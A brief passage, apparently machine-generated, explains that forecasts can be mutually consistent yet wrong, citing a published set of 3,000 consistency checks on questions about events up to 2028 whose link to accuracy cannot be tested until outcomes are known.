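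Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, and it can take years to find out. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. Researchers can already use these checks to find contradictions, but they can't test whether the most consistent forecasters are the most accurate until the outcomes are known.
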